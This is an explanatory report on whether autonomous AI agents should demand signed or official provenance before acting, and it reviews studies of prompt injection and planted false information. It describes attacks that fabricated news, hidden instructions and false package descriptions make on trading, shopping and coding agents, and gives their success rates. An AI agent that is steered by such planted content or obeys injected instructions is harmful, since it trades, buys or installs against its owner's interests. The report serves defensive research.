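# Should autonomous AI agents demand content provenance before taking consequential actions?

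## What agents act on and what provenance can show

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can place an order, send a payment or write to a stranger without a person approving each step. Wang and Saxena (2026) report in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that the American broker Robinhood already lets ordinary investors connect outside AI agents to their trading accounts, and that Interactive Brokers and Public.com have since done the same. Such an agent bases its decisions on market prices, company announcements, news stories and social media posts. Some of that material comes from people with a reason to lie, and faking it costs almost nothing. This is the reason for the proposal that agents should act only on information with known provenance, meaning evidence of where content came from and how it was changed.

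An agent that manages a small share portfolio for one owner might read a post before the market opens saying that police arrested the chief executive of a company in the portfolio overnight. The post has no signature and comes from an account with no particular standing. Selling early could spare the owner a loss if the post is true, but would mean selling a sound investment on a false report if it isn't.

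Wang and Saxena used a fabricated report of this kind as one of their test items. Their agent receives a snapshot of the market (prices, trading volume, technical indicators) and some text, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold, and in what quantity. They recorded the agent's decision without the fabricated item, then added the item and counted the attack as a success if the action or the quantity changed.

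### False information and hidden instructions

Most work on agent security concerns a different attack, prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as placing instructions in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling any visiting agent to forward its user's emails. The standard defence is to separate instructions from data. *SecPO* (2026) describes how developers mark the user's request as trusted and everything the agent retrieves as untrusted, then train the model on simulated attacks until it follows instructions only from the trusted part.

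The post about the arrest gets past this defence because it contains no instruction. The agent uses it as data, as its owner intended. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) illustrates the difference with two messages aimed at an agent shopping for airline tickets. Both offer a ticket for £100. The first adds a command to ignore competitors, even if they are cheaper. The second adds only a claim that buyers get 90% of the price back after three days, which does harm if the seller is lying. A filter that looks for commands could catch the first message but not the second.

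Wang and Saxena tested prompt injection and fabricated news on the same trading agent, over roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 American stocks. Prompt injection changed the decision in 14% of trials on average, and fabricated news in 62%. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so these figures should not be taken as rates for current agents. It makes sense that fabricated news worked more often, because an agent told to trade on news can act on a false report that the chief executive is in custody while still pursuing its goal. An injected instruction to ignore that goal conflicts with it.

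In practice, hidden commands and planted false information overlap. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people, with a plausible story to support the request. In *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind classification of such attacks, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues put hidden commands in one category and content that corrupts an agent's reasoning without an overt command in another, but they allow that a single attack may use both. This report uses "planted false information" to mean false content put where an agent will read it as evidence, whatever else comes with it.

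Wang and Saxena argue that even a better filter could not recognise a lie by examining only the text. A fabricated report of an arrest and a genuine one can have the same vocabulary, structure and urgent tone, so the wording cannot show whether the arrest happened. A filter tuned to catch more fakes will therefore also block more real breaking news, by about the same amount. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the text, and provenance is one candidate.

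### Which actions are consequential

The dispute is about consequential actions, those that are expensive or hard to undo. Nobody proposes that an agent should check a signature before it summarises a post for its owner. A bank transfer to a stranger is consequential, and so is disclosing a password, which nobody can reverse. A share sale is an intermediate case, because the agent can buy the shares back an hour later, but only at the price at that time.

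OpenAI borrows two terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs both a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the post is the source and the ability to place orders is the sink. If the agent couldn't place orders, the same false post would lead to a wrong sentence in a morning briefing.

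The size of an action matters as well as its reversibility. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, false good news led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to commit about $16,000 of it. An agent allowed to move only $200 on the same evidence would have made the same mistake with far less money. IMDA, Singapore's authority for digital industries and media, similarly advises organisations in its governance framework for agents to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

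### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

The strongest form of provenance uses digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. To sign a file, software computes a *hash*, a short code derived from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel or comma does. The software then uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the file exactly and that whoever made the signature had the secret key.

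A public key is only a long number, however, and a fraudster can publish one and claim it belongs to a newspaper. To link keys to their holders, organisations called certificate authorities vet applicants and issue certificates. A certificate is a short document, signed with the authority's own key, which states that a given key belongs to a given holder. A higher authority may vouch for that authority in turn. The chain ends at a trust list, which names the authorities that the checking software accepts without further proof. If a secret key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, and software that checks the certificate's status will then reject new signatures made with that key.

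Web browsers have relied on this arrangement for decades, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) uses it too. C2PA is an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Its open standard for signed provenance records is known publicly as Content Credentials. C2PA uses the same type of certificate as browsers but keeps its own trust list, because deciding who may sign media is a different problem from deciding who may run a website (C2PA, 2025).

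### One photograph through C2PA

Suppose the post now appears with a press photographer's picture of the chief executive walking into a police station, taken with a camera that supports the standard.

When the camera takes a picture, it gathers statements about the picture, which the C2PA specification calls assertions. They can include the camera model, the location and a small thumbnail. Two kinds are compulsory. One lists the actions that produced the file, in this case that the camera created it. The other is the *hard binding*, a hash of the picture that ties the record to this specific file. The camera then lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera embeds in the image file. An independent time-stamping service can add proof that the file and its manifest existed at a certain moment,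 so software can still check the signature after the signing certificate has expired.

An editor at the news agency crops the picture. Cropping changes the contents, so the old hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard writes and signs a new manifest, which records the crop and lists the original photograph as the parent. This creates a chain of records, the latest of which describes the current file.

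The agent calls a validator, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The validator also checks the signature on the claim, follows the certificates up to the trust list, and checks whether the certificate was in force when the signer used it. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three possible results. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the record or the picture, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list. The third result is that the validator found no credentials.

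An agent that stops at a "trusted" result may have learned only that a recognised camera or editing program produced the file, not which news agency vouches for it. *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), from the news industry's standards body, IPTC, explains that under the current rules only hardware and software can sign manifests. A publisher that wants to put its name to a picture adds an identity statement and signs it with a second certificate, which validators check against other lists, including IPTC's list of verified news publishers. Someone deciding whether to sell shares needs to know the publisher, but IPTC admits outlets to its list because they publish news and does not judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

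The absence of credentials is harder to interpret, and official advice differs. C2PA's guidance recommends caution towards content whose credentials are missing or invalid. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, warns that missing provenance should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may leave it out to protect their privacy or because their tools do not support it. An agent deciding whether to sell has to choose even when it is unsure how to weigh missing credentials, whereas a human reader can reserve judgment.

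The post about the arrest is text. The standard includes a way to embed manifests in plain text, but the NSA and its partners describe text as the least tested medium, since a sentence often lacks the room for attached data that an image file has.

### When the manifest has gone

Manifests are easily lost. Many websites discard attached data when they process an upload, and screenshots don't capture it. IPTC notes that LinkedIn displays a badge on credentialed images but strips the credentials from the copy it shows, so a reader who downloads that copy has nothing to validate.

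A missing manifest can be recovered with an invisible watermark. The publisher hides a small identifier in the image's pixels, where it can survive cropping, colour changes and screenshots, and keeps a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A validator that detects the watermark uses the identifier to look up the manifest. *Fingerprinting* can also recover the manifest, without altering the image. Software computes a compact description of how the image looks and searches the repository for a match. C2PA calls both methods soft bindings.

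The hash in a hard binding either matches or does not, but the watermark detectors and fingerprint searches used for soft bindings rely on statistics and can miss a real match or report a false one. C2PA also acknowledges that attackers can sometimes remove or imitate a watermark. If a website has recompressed the photograph, the original hash will not match it, and the recovered manifest describes a picture that closely resembles this one. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison, which is sensible for a person checking one image, but an agent would have to judge how similar the two pictures are instead of relying on a cryptographic check.

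### Origin and truth

Suppose every check succeeds. The manifest is intact, the camera is on the trust list, and a well-known news agency has signed its identity statement. The agent can conclude that the news agency published this photograph and that nobody has altered it since, but not that police arrested the chief executive. She may have gone to the station as a witness, or to report a burglary.

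C2PA's white paper disclaims any judgement on whether provenance data is "true", and IPTC and the NSA make the same reservation. Wang and Saxena write that "a signature binds origin, not truth". Signed content can be false without being forged, because honest publishers make mistakes and dishonest ones can obtain certificates.

How useful proof of origin is depends on the claim. When a company announces a dividend, the announcement is very nearly the event, so proof that the company made it settles most of what an investor wants to know. An arrest happens outside the company, which may not have heard about it yet or may prefer to say nothing, and a news agency can only pass on what somebody told its reporter. Proof of origin still helps here because the agent can take the source's record into account, and an impostor can't pose as a trusted source as easily. But the agent also needs an estimate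 of how reliable the source is on this subject, which cryptography does not provide.

### What an agent could check

Instead of asking for a signed file, an agent could check an official channel where the issuer is expected to speak, such as the company's website, its verified account, or EDGAR, the US securities regulator's filing system. The evidence is then where the statement appeared, and the statement itself may be unsigned. In this case, the agent would ignore the post and look for a filing, which would give the company's own account. If there is no filing, the arrest may be invented, or the company's lawyers may still be drafting one.

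The agent could also check a signed price feed, which lets software confirm who supplied the prices. The signature shows that the provider published a price, but not why the price is what it is. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Within three minutes, by the estimate Wang and Saxena cite, the S&P 500 lost $136 billion in value. Both the account and the fall in prices were real, so an agent that checked the account and then looked to an authentic price feed for confirmation would have found that the two agreed, even though there had been no explosions.

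There are three positions on what the portfolio agent should do with its post. The strictest, which is among the defences Wang and Saxena propose, is that the agent should not trade the shares until the news arrives with a signature from the issuer or through an official channel. Schlichtkrull would have the agent investigate the claim by looking for independent evidence of an arrest and for reasons to trust or distrust the source. OpenAI assumes that some lies will get past any check the agent makes, so it focuses on restricting what the agent can do when it is deceived.

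## The case for acting only on signed or official information

The strictest position is that an agent should wait for signed or official information before it acts. This applies the computer security principle of integrity, which Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Davi Ottenheimer set out in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), an essay for the magazine IEEE Spectrum. They define integrity as a guarantee that nobody changes data without authorisation and that every change can be verified. The most relevant part here is input integrity, the quality and authenticity of the data entering a system. To protect it, they call for authenticated sources, cryptographic signatures on sensor data, and enough different input channels to check one against another.

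Schneier and Ottenheimer think this matters more as people hand decisions to machines. A person sometimes notices that something is off, but an autonomous system may miss the warning signs and make the damage far worse. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay on Schneier's blog, describes an agent's work using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The problem starts at the first step, because agents have to base their decisions on observations they cannot trust. In 2026, Schneier said that no company should let AI access its sensitive data without integrity, according to SC Media.

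The essay's list of past failures suggests that signatures would solve only part of the problem. In 2024, scammers cloned the voices of people's relatives and persuaded the victims to send money. A reliable way to authenticate the caller would have exposed them. The list also includes a 2018 Boeing 737 MAX crash, in which faulty sensor data led the flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly. The sensor was part of the aircraft, so a signature on its readings would have been valid even though the readings were wrong. Comparing them with a second sensor's readings would have helped more. Schneier and Ottenheimer also ask for cross-checking, so they support requiring provenance but don't treat it as sufficient.

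### One false report and many agents

Franklin and colleagues describe how a fabricated financial report might harm a whole market as well as the owner of one deceived agent. Agents with similar models and goals tend to respond to the same news in the same way. The first to read the report sell, and the price falls. Other agents, including some that never saw the report, treat the falling price as a signal to sell, which pushes it down further. They cite as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, when one large automated sell order set off rapid trading among high-frequency algorithms until few buyers remained.

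The Flash Crash shows that automated traders can amplify a shock, but not that a fake report can start one, because a genuine order set it off. The hacked Associated Press account in 2013 is better evidence of that. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap in the paper has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, describes market-wide traps as a more theoretical threat that should emerge as agents become common.

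Wang and Saxena raise a similar concern, based on their trading experiments. Human traders disagree about the news, so somebody is usually willing to buy when others sell. Thousands of agents reading the same feeds through the same few models would disagree much less. But Wang and Saxena simulated one account at a time and did not model how the agents' own orders would affect prices, so they cannot say how many agents it would take to cause a crash.

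Requiring a signed source would remove the easiest way to start such a cascade. The agents would still move together, because they would all react to a genuine filing at the same moment.

Franklin and colleagues propose remedies that are looser than a signature requirement. They suggest filters that judge a source's credibility before the agent reads it, and web standards and verification protocols that let sites declare content meant for AI. They also suggest reputation scores for the rest of the web, and want agents to give citations that users can check. An agent built this way would favour sources with a good record, whereas an agent under the strict rule would act only on information that is signed or comes from an official channel.

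### How often fabricated news changed a decision

The most direct evidence for the strict rule comes from Wang and Saxena. They wrote 62 fabricated items, of which 25 used five deception techniques and 37 imitated seven kinds of event that move share prices, such as takeovers and regulatory decisions. In the main test, they showed the agent each of the 25 deception items ten times for each of the 15 stocks, for a total of 3,750 runs. Another 3,000 runs used prompt injection, and the rest were follow-up tests. As a control, they ran the agent 150 times with nothing added, and its decision never changed.

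The averages already given, 62% for fabricated news and 14% for prompt injection, conceal a good deal of variation.

| What the researchers added | Share of decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A fabricated hard fact, such as an arrest | 79% |
| A fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 62% |
| Selectively chosen evidence | 53% |
| A vague claim about market sentiment | 51% |
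| Prompt injection (average of four kinds) | 14% |

The last figure slightly understates how well prompt injection works, because one of the four kinds tries to misuse the agent's tools and this agent had none. Without that kind, the average is 16%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

Two of the fabricated facts, including the overnight arrest of a chief executive, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Other results depended on what the agent had planned to do. The fake indicator panel changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold, but only 12% when it had planned to buy, because the real indicators already supported buying. Fabricated facts worked in both situations, because prices and moving averages don't show whether someone has been arrested.

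Some of the changed decisions may have been reasonable. In a separate test with 22 of the event items, the fabrications changed 543 decisions. In 474 of them, the agent bought or sold as the false report implied. In another 60, it only cancelled a planned purchase, as an investor might sensibly do after hearing an unconfirmed report of an arrest.

The owner also lost less than one would expect from the success rates. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and another $10,000 borrowed. One false item changed the final result by $125 or less on average. False bad news repeated throughout the period cost the owner $309 on average, while repeated false good news left the owner $1,309 better off, mostly because one stock happened to rise. The attacker chose the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on how prices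 moved. Two months and six stocks are too few to estimate an expected loss, but the backtest is better evidence that a stranger can steer the account than that one false post will ruin it.

### Attribution that anyone can type

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named authority or the signs of urgency from the arrest report, but left its claim unchanged, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Hedged wording reduced success by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to surface signs of credibility rather than to evidence. The test was small, with five runs for each change of wording and one stock for each item.

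More charitably, an agent that discounts an unattributed rumour is doing what a careful reader does, because a report that names the investigators gives the reader more to judge it by than one that doesn't. The agent's mistake is to accept the name as genuine when anybody can type one. It already bases its decision on attribution, and a signature would let it check whether the attribution is true, which may be the paper's best argument for provenance.

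The agent made one useful check on its own, which was whether a news item concerned the company under consideration. Fabricated items about a different company changed only 7% of decisions. The agent did not check whether the reported event had happened. When the researchers surrounded one false item with up to 240 other headlines, the false item still succeeded every time. However, the other headlines were all general market commentary, and none contradicted the false one.

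The effect also varied with the kind of event. Fabricated regulatory news changed 67% of decisions and fabricated news about a company's management or insiders changed 64%, while false claims about market mood changed the fewest, at 26%. This supports the strict view, because an accountable body usually knows whether events of the first two kinds happened, but no official source could confirm or deny a change in market mood.

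### Larger models

All of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, but two larger models also acted on false information when Wang and Saxena tested them with five of their strongest items on five stocks. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicator panel and the fake agreement among sources, both of which contradicted data it already had, but it acted on fabricated hard facts in 93% of trials. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, changed its decision in 45% of trials overall, compared with 44% for GPT-4o.

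The researchers take this to mean that reasoning is no defence, which seems too strong. GPT-5's rate on fabricated hard facts alone was 43%, less than half of GPT-4o's, and it never acted on them for the two stocks in which it had no position. Its average was as high as GPT-4o's partly because it was misled by the fake indicators in 60% of trials. The samples are small, and the researchers could not switch off the randomness in GPT-5's answers as they could with GPT-4o-mini, so some of the changes may be noise.

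In most of the experiments, the researchers explicitly labeled the fabricated item as adversarial. In a test across three vendors, which produced a more troubling result, they also placed it unlabeled at the top of a real news feed, as a deployed agent would encounter it.

| Model | Decisions changed, item labelled | Decisions changed, item unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
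| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the fakes until the label was removed. The item also moved from the end of the text to the beginning at the same time, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The researchers chose the twelve items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so these rates are higher than an ordinary mix of fakes would give.

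None of these models is among the newest as of December 2026. Wang and Saxena justify using cheap, fast models by arguing that a small investor's agent makes many decisions a day and that news loses its trading value while a slower model runs. That is a reasonable guess about what people deploy, but it doesn't show how much protection an owner could now get by paying for the best model available. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on hard facts suggests it could be a fair amount.

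However, the strict view doesn't depend on the exact rate. A more capable model can detect when a report contradicts its other information. If there is no contradiction, the model can only estimate how plausible the report is, and an attacker can choose a plausible lie.

### Filters that read only the text

Wang and Saxena generalize the point about text. Any filter that uses only a report's text to decide whether to block it must treat a fabricated report and a genuine one the same way if their text is identical.

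If fabricated and genuine reports show every combination of wording, structure and tone equally often, any filter that relies on those features will block the same share of both on average. In a feed with ten fakes and 1,000 genuine urgent reports, a filter that stopped six of the fakes would on average also stop 600 of the genuine reports. When the two populations differ somewhat, a filter can do better, but the share of fakes it blocks can exceed the share of genuine reports it blocks by at most the total variation distance, a standard measure of the difference between the populations.

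The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether fake and genuine reports look alike. The paper's evidence for this is indirect. The researchers found that the agent reacts to named sources and urgency, which genuine breaking news also has, but they did not run a filter on a large collection of real and fabricated reports and count its errors. Many fakes are probably clumsier than the news they imitate, and a filter could catch those easily. A filter built on a language model could also use the model's own knowledge, for example to reject a report that police have arrested somebody who died last year.

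Neither point helps the filter against a careful attacker, who can copy the style of real reports and pick a claim that fits the known facts. The fakes that matter are the ones designed to get through, even if the average fake is easy to spot. Wang and Saxena argue convincingly that there is a limit to what filters can do against such attackers, but they have not shown how close existing filters come to it.

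It also provides less support for signatures than it may seem to. The researchers write in one passage that only provenance or the agent's own market data can separate a fake arrest from a real one, but later they add agreement between independent sources. The longer list is right, because any information from outside the text would do if the attacker cannot control it. The advantage of a signature over the alternatives is that software can check it mechanically. An attacker chooses every word of a post and may open several accounts to repeat it, but he cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key. The check also does not rely on the judgement of a model that has just read a persuasive story.

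### The issuer-signed rule

Wang and Saxena derive the rule that the agent should act only on claims that an issuer has signed. For example, they would accept the identifier of an EDGAR filing as evidence, but not a post signed by its own author. A filing identifier is not strictly a signature, since anyone can copy one into a post. The agent would have to look up the filing and read it on EDGAR, which is a check of an official channel.

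Under this rule, the portfolio agent's response to the arrest report would no longer depend on whether the post names the police, how urgent it sounds or which model the owner pays for.

Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the rule blocks some true news along with the fakes, because true news often starts as an unsigned rumour. They add that the rule "needs infrastructure nobody has yet", and they expect people to adopt defences that limit the size of a trade first. They did not test the rule; the only defence they measured was a pipeline in which one agent weighs the assessments of several others.

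They would have learned little from testing the rule on their benchmark anyway. They assume an attacker who can only post on public channels, and explicitly exclude anyone who takes over a major news outlet. The assumed attacker has no access to an issuer's key or to EDGAR, so the rule would stop every attack by construction. The rule's real failure rate depends on how often attackers obtain keys, certificates or official accounts, which the experiments don't measure.

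The word "issuer" also causes a problem. A company can sign the announcement that it will buy back shares or that its finance chief has resigned, but some events in the benchmark come from other parties. Governments impose export controls, and short-sellers, who profit when a share price falls, publish critical reports that the company will never sign. If the agent acted only on what companies say about themselves, each company could stop it from acting on bad news by not signing that news. A workable rule has to specify which sources the agent may rely on for each kind of event.

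### Who may speak about what

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies this question with agents that choose software. A programmer asks an agent to add a component, and the agent finds two candidate packages in a public registry. The publisher of one has falsely written in that package's description that the other is no longer maintained. The publisher has a genuine account, has not broken into any system and has given the agent no instruction. The researchers built 72 such pairs across four registries. In every pair, the registry's own data, such as the date of the last release, favoured the honest package.

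Without a defence, the agent chose the dishonest package in all 72 cases. When the researchers attached a valid signature to the dishonest entry, the agent still chose that package in 69. In half of its replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature was genuine, since a real publisher had signed its own package, but it did not show that the publisher knew anything about a competitor. An agent that checks only whether a signature is valid can be more confident in a falsehood than it would have been without the check.

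The agent lacked a test of *standing*, which checks whether the speaker is entitled to make this kind of claim about this subject. In Louck and colleagues' definition, a claim has a speaker *s*, a subject *u* and a predicate *p*, the property attributed to the subject. The speaker has standing if and only if *s* = *u*, meaning that it is talking about itself, or *s* belongs to *Authority*(*p*), the set of parties the platform has designated for claims of that kind. A registry might let a recognised security team announce flaws in anyone's software, while an ordinary publisher could describe only its own. The test is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to settle whether the claim is true. Software can look up identities, but not whether a rival's developers have stopped work.

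When the researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, the agent again chose the dishonest package 72 times out of 72. It repeated the attribution and then reasoned as if the claim were established. A general warning that descriptions are unverified reduced the number to 51. A note beside the offending sentence, telling the agent not to let it decide the choice, reduced the number to three. In one of those three cases, the agent mistook the note for the registry's own warning about the honest package. When software removed the sentence before the agent decided, no attack succeeded on that model. Advocates of the strict rule can cite these results, which suggest that ordinary software should enforce a provenance requirement instead of passing the provenance to the model as one more fact to consider.

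Knowing the source was not enough, even when software enforced the policy. Louck and colleagues tested CaMeL, a published defence that tracks the source of each piece of data and applies a policy to it. CaMeL has no policies for software registries, so they wrote their own. A strict policy stopped all 131 attacks that had worked without a defence, but it also refused all 348 legitimate choices, because every candidate came from a search and none counted as trusted. A policy that trusted each publisher as the source of its own package name let all 131 attacks through. Their own method, which checks standing and removes only the offending sentence, stopped 130 of the 131 attacks and changed none of the 348 legitimate choices.

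They also ran the attack on 13 more models, some newer than those in the trading study. It worked in 51% of decisions on average, and larger or newer models were not consistently more resistant. The attack failed in all 24 trials on GPT-5.5, but succeeded in 10 of 24 on Claude Opus 5 and in 63 of 72 on Mistral NeMo, a small model. When the researchers removed the sentence, about a tenth of the successful attacks still worked. They had predicted that this would happen on at most one model, but it happened on seven.

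The method is fallible because it relies on a language model to work out whom each sentence is about. Two such models flagged a similar share of ordinary descriptions but mostly disagreed about which ones. A more basic limit is that checking for standing does not catch lies a speaker tells about itself. A company that invents its own earnings still has standing to report them, and its signature will be valid.

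Louck and colleagues did not test financial news, but under their definition an issuer-signed rule would need a list of who has standing to report each kind of event that moves share prices. Registries already decide who may set which field, but someone would have to draw up the equivalent list for these events. For the arrest, the police force or the court has standing, not the company. A news agency is neither the subject of the story nor automatically an authority on it, so even a correctly signed report from a reputable agency would fail the test until someone added the agency to the list for arrests. If the list named only the police and the courts, the portfolio agent would still be holding the shares when every newspaper was reporting the arrest.

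## The case for checking the claim against independent evidence

A human investor who saw the arrest in every newspaper would not wait for a court to sign a statement. Schlichtkrull thinks an agent should behave much the same way. Under this approach, a signature is neither required nor always enough for an agent to act on a report.

Schlichtkrull starts by observing that "persuadability is a feature, not a bug". People send agents onto the web so that the agents will adjust their actions to what they find, and an agent that nothing could persuade would be useless for choosing an airline. The difficulty is knowing what to resist. An agent can't tell this from a report's wording, so he proposes borrowing the methods of professional fact-checkers, which automated fact-checking researchers have been trying to reproduce in software since about 2014.

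### From claim to decision

In the first of the proposal's five steps, the agent chooses which claims to check, because searching takes time and money. It can skip a claim if little depends on it or if the answer is already nearly certain. The portfolio agent could ignore a remark about the chief executive's taste in cars, but a report of her arrest would justify a search.

Next, the agent retrieves evidence from several places. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of earlier fact-checks, since false claims tend to come back. Researchers who build fact-checking systems regard using these databases as cheating, because new claims haven't been checked yet, but an agent can use any source that helps.

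The agent then judges the sources by checking who runs the account that posted the news and whether that account has been reliable before. Fact-checking software has traditionally left this step out. The agent next decides whether to believe the claim and explains the decision to its owner, who may notice a deception that the agent missed.

How much this differs from the strict rule depends on what the agent decides to do when evidence is missing. In the first minutes after the post appears, a search will often find nothing to confirm or deny an arrest. If the agent's default is to leave the shares alone, it behaves just like an agent waiting for a signature. If its default is to sell, the search has given it no protection. Schlichtkrull asks for well-defined behaviour when evidence is missing or contradictory, but doesn't say what that behaviour should be.

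### Sixty false documents

To test whether fact-checking would help, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of a language model, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, an agent doing research for a user has found a misleading document, such as an advertisement claiming that a crypto fund earns steady monthly returns of 8% to 12%. The agent must answer yes or no when asked whether it should pass this information on to the user.

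He put the question to 19 models in four ways. In the first, the model saw only the document. In the others, he added a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
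| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

The figures are the shares of misleading documents that the model passed on. Claude Sonnet 4 did best without help but still passed on most of them. Appeals from fake charities fooled nearly every model every time. General advice was a weak remedy. Grok 3 still passed on 65% of the documents, down from 91.7%, when given the system prompt that xAI published for its Grok chatbot, which includes a warning not to trust sources blindly.

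The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models. This partly supports demanding provenance, because information about the source helped more than a rebuttal of the message. But the warnings described how trustworthy the source was, which a signature does not show.

One large gap in the experiment is that all 60 documents were misleading, so a model that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, relayed only 3.3% of the documents once it saw a fact-check. Schlichtkrull takes this as a sign that the model uses fact-checks well, but it may just refuse more readily when given one. There is no way to tell without some genuine documents in the set.

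The other gap is that he gave the model both aids. He told the model in the prompt that it had "also found" the fact-check, which he had written to refute that particular document. The experiment therefore tests the decision step assuming that the model has already retrieved evidence and judged sources perfectly.

### When the agent has to find the evidence

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested agents that did their own searching. The researchers generated four miniature internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, and asked questions that a model could answer only by reading the articles. Several independent articles supported each true claim. When the researchers placed a single false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could search and read almost without limit.

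GPT-5 barely used that freedom. It made 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article present and 6.45 without it. The questions were still answerable, since the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%, although the researchers tested a small sample on one of the four worlds. The prompt didn't require the agents to corroborate anything, and GPT-5 is over a year old, so a current model with explicit instructions might do much better. Still, the result shows that an agent may not check a claim even when it is free to do so.

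Fact-checking software does check claims against independent evidence, with mixed success. Schlichtkrull puts the best systems' accuracy at 60% to 65% on real-world claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 75.2% accuracy for the best earlier system on a development set, where the software had to choose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. All of these systems use models from 2025 or earlier.

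In *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a web search tool, credibility ratings for 2,847 sources and a way to run calculations. On political statements with six possible grades of truthfulness, the full system was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for GPT-4o alone. Removing web search lowered its accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, and removing the source ratings lowered it by 2.0.

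Here evidence about the claim helped more than evidence about the source, the reverse of Schlichtkrull's result. This is probably because he wrote each warning for the source at hand, whereas Cui and colleagues looked up whole websites in a list with three grades. Ratings of that sort don't cover an account that appeared last week. With either kind of evidence, the gains are far smaller than when a researcher supplies the right evidence.

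### Five pages and one guess

Even a diligent search can mislead if the sources it finds all depend on each other. Suppose three news outlets each report a true event with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. One report multiplies the odds that the event happened by 4. Three reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, if the outlets investigated separately, but by only 4 if two of them copied the first. An agent that treats the copies as separate evidence will be far too confident, and an attacker needs to fool only one outlet that others copy.

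*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models notice when sources that agree are not independent. Its 100 scenarios are about invented subjects, such as the founding date of a town that doesn't exist. The model receives five web pages that give the same answer, along with a note of which page cites which. All the citations lead back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The model must answer the question and state how well established the answer is. Presenting the answer as established fact counts as citation laundering.

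They also made 96 matched controls in which at least two primary records that don't cite each other support the claim. The controls fill the gap in Schlichtkrull's experiment, because a model that doubts everything can't do well on both sets.

Seven of the twelve models laundered between 29% and 96% of the weak claims. The other five laundered at most 5% and still accepted 79% to 100% of the controls. When the six worst models laundered a claim, 79% of their answers cited agreement among several sources, mistaking repetitions of the same guess for corroboration.

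The better models had low rates for two different reasons. Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs of cases in which every page had the same neutral wording, so no page included an admission that its claim was a guess. The cases in each pair differed only in two citations, which made the pages all depend on a single origin in one case and on two independent origins in the other.

| Model | Weak claims called established | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
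|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 89% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| o3 | 5% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4% | 93% |

Haiku and Sonnet had looked almost perfect, but they were mostly reacting to the original source's statement that its claim was a guess. On the neutral pages, which left that statement out, they accepted more than half of the claims that rested on a single source. Of the twelve models, only o3, Opus and GPT-5.5 responded strongly to the citations themselves, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers tested separately. Capable models can evidently learn to distinguish repetition of one source from independent confirmation. The neutral pages are the more relevant test for attacks, because someone who plants a false story is unlikely to describe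 it as a guess.

The exact rates depend on which model wrote the scenarios. When o3 or Gemini wrote them instead of Claude Opus, the five worst commercial models laundered far fewer claims, while the five commercial models that were already close to zero stayed there.

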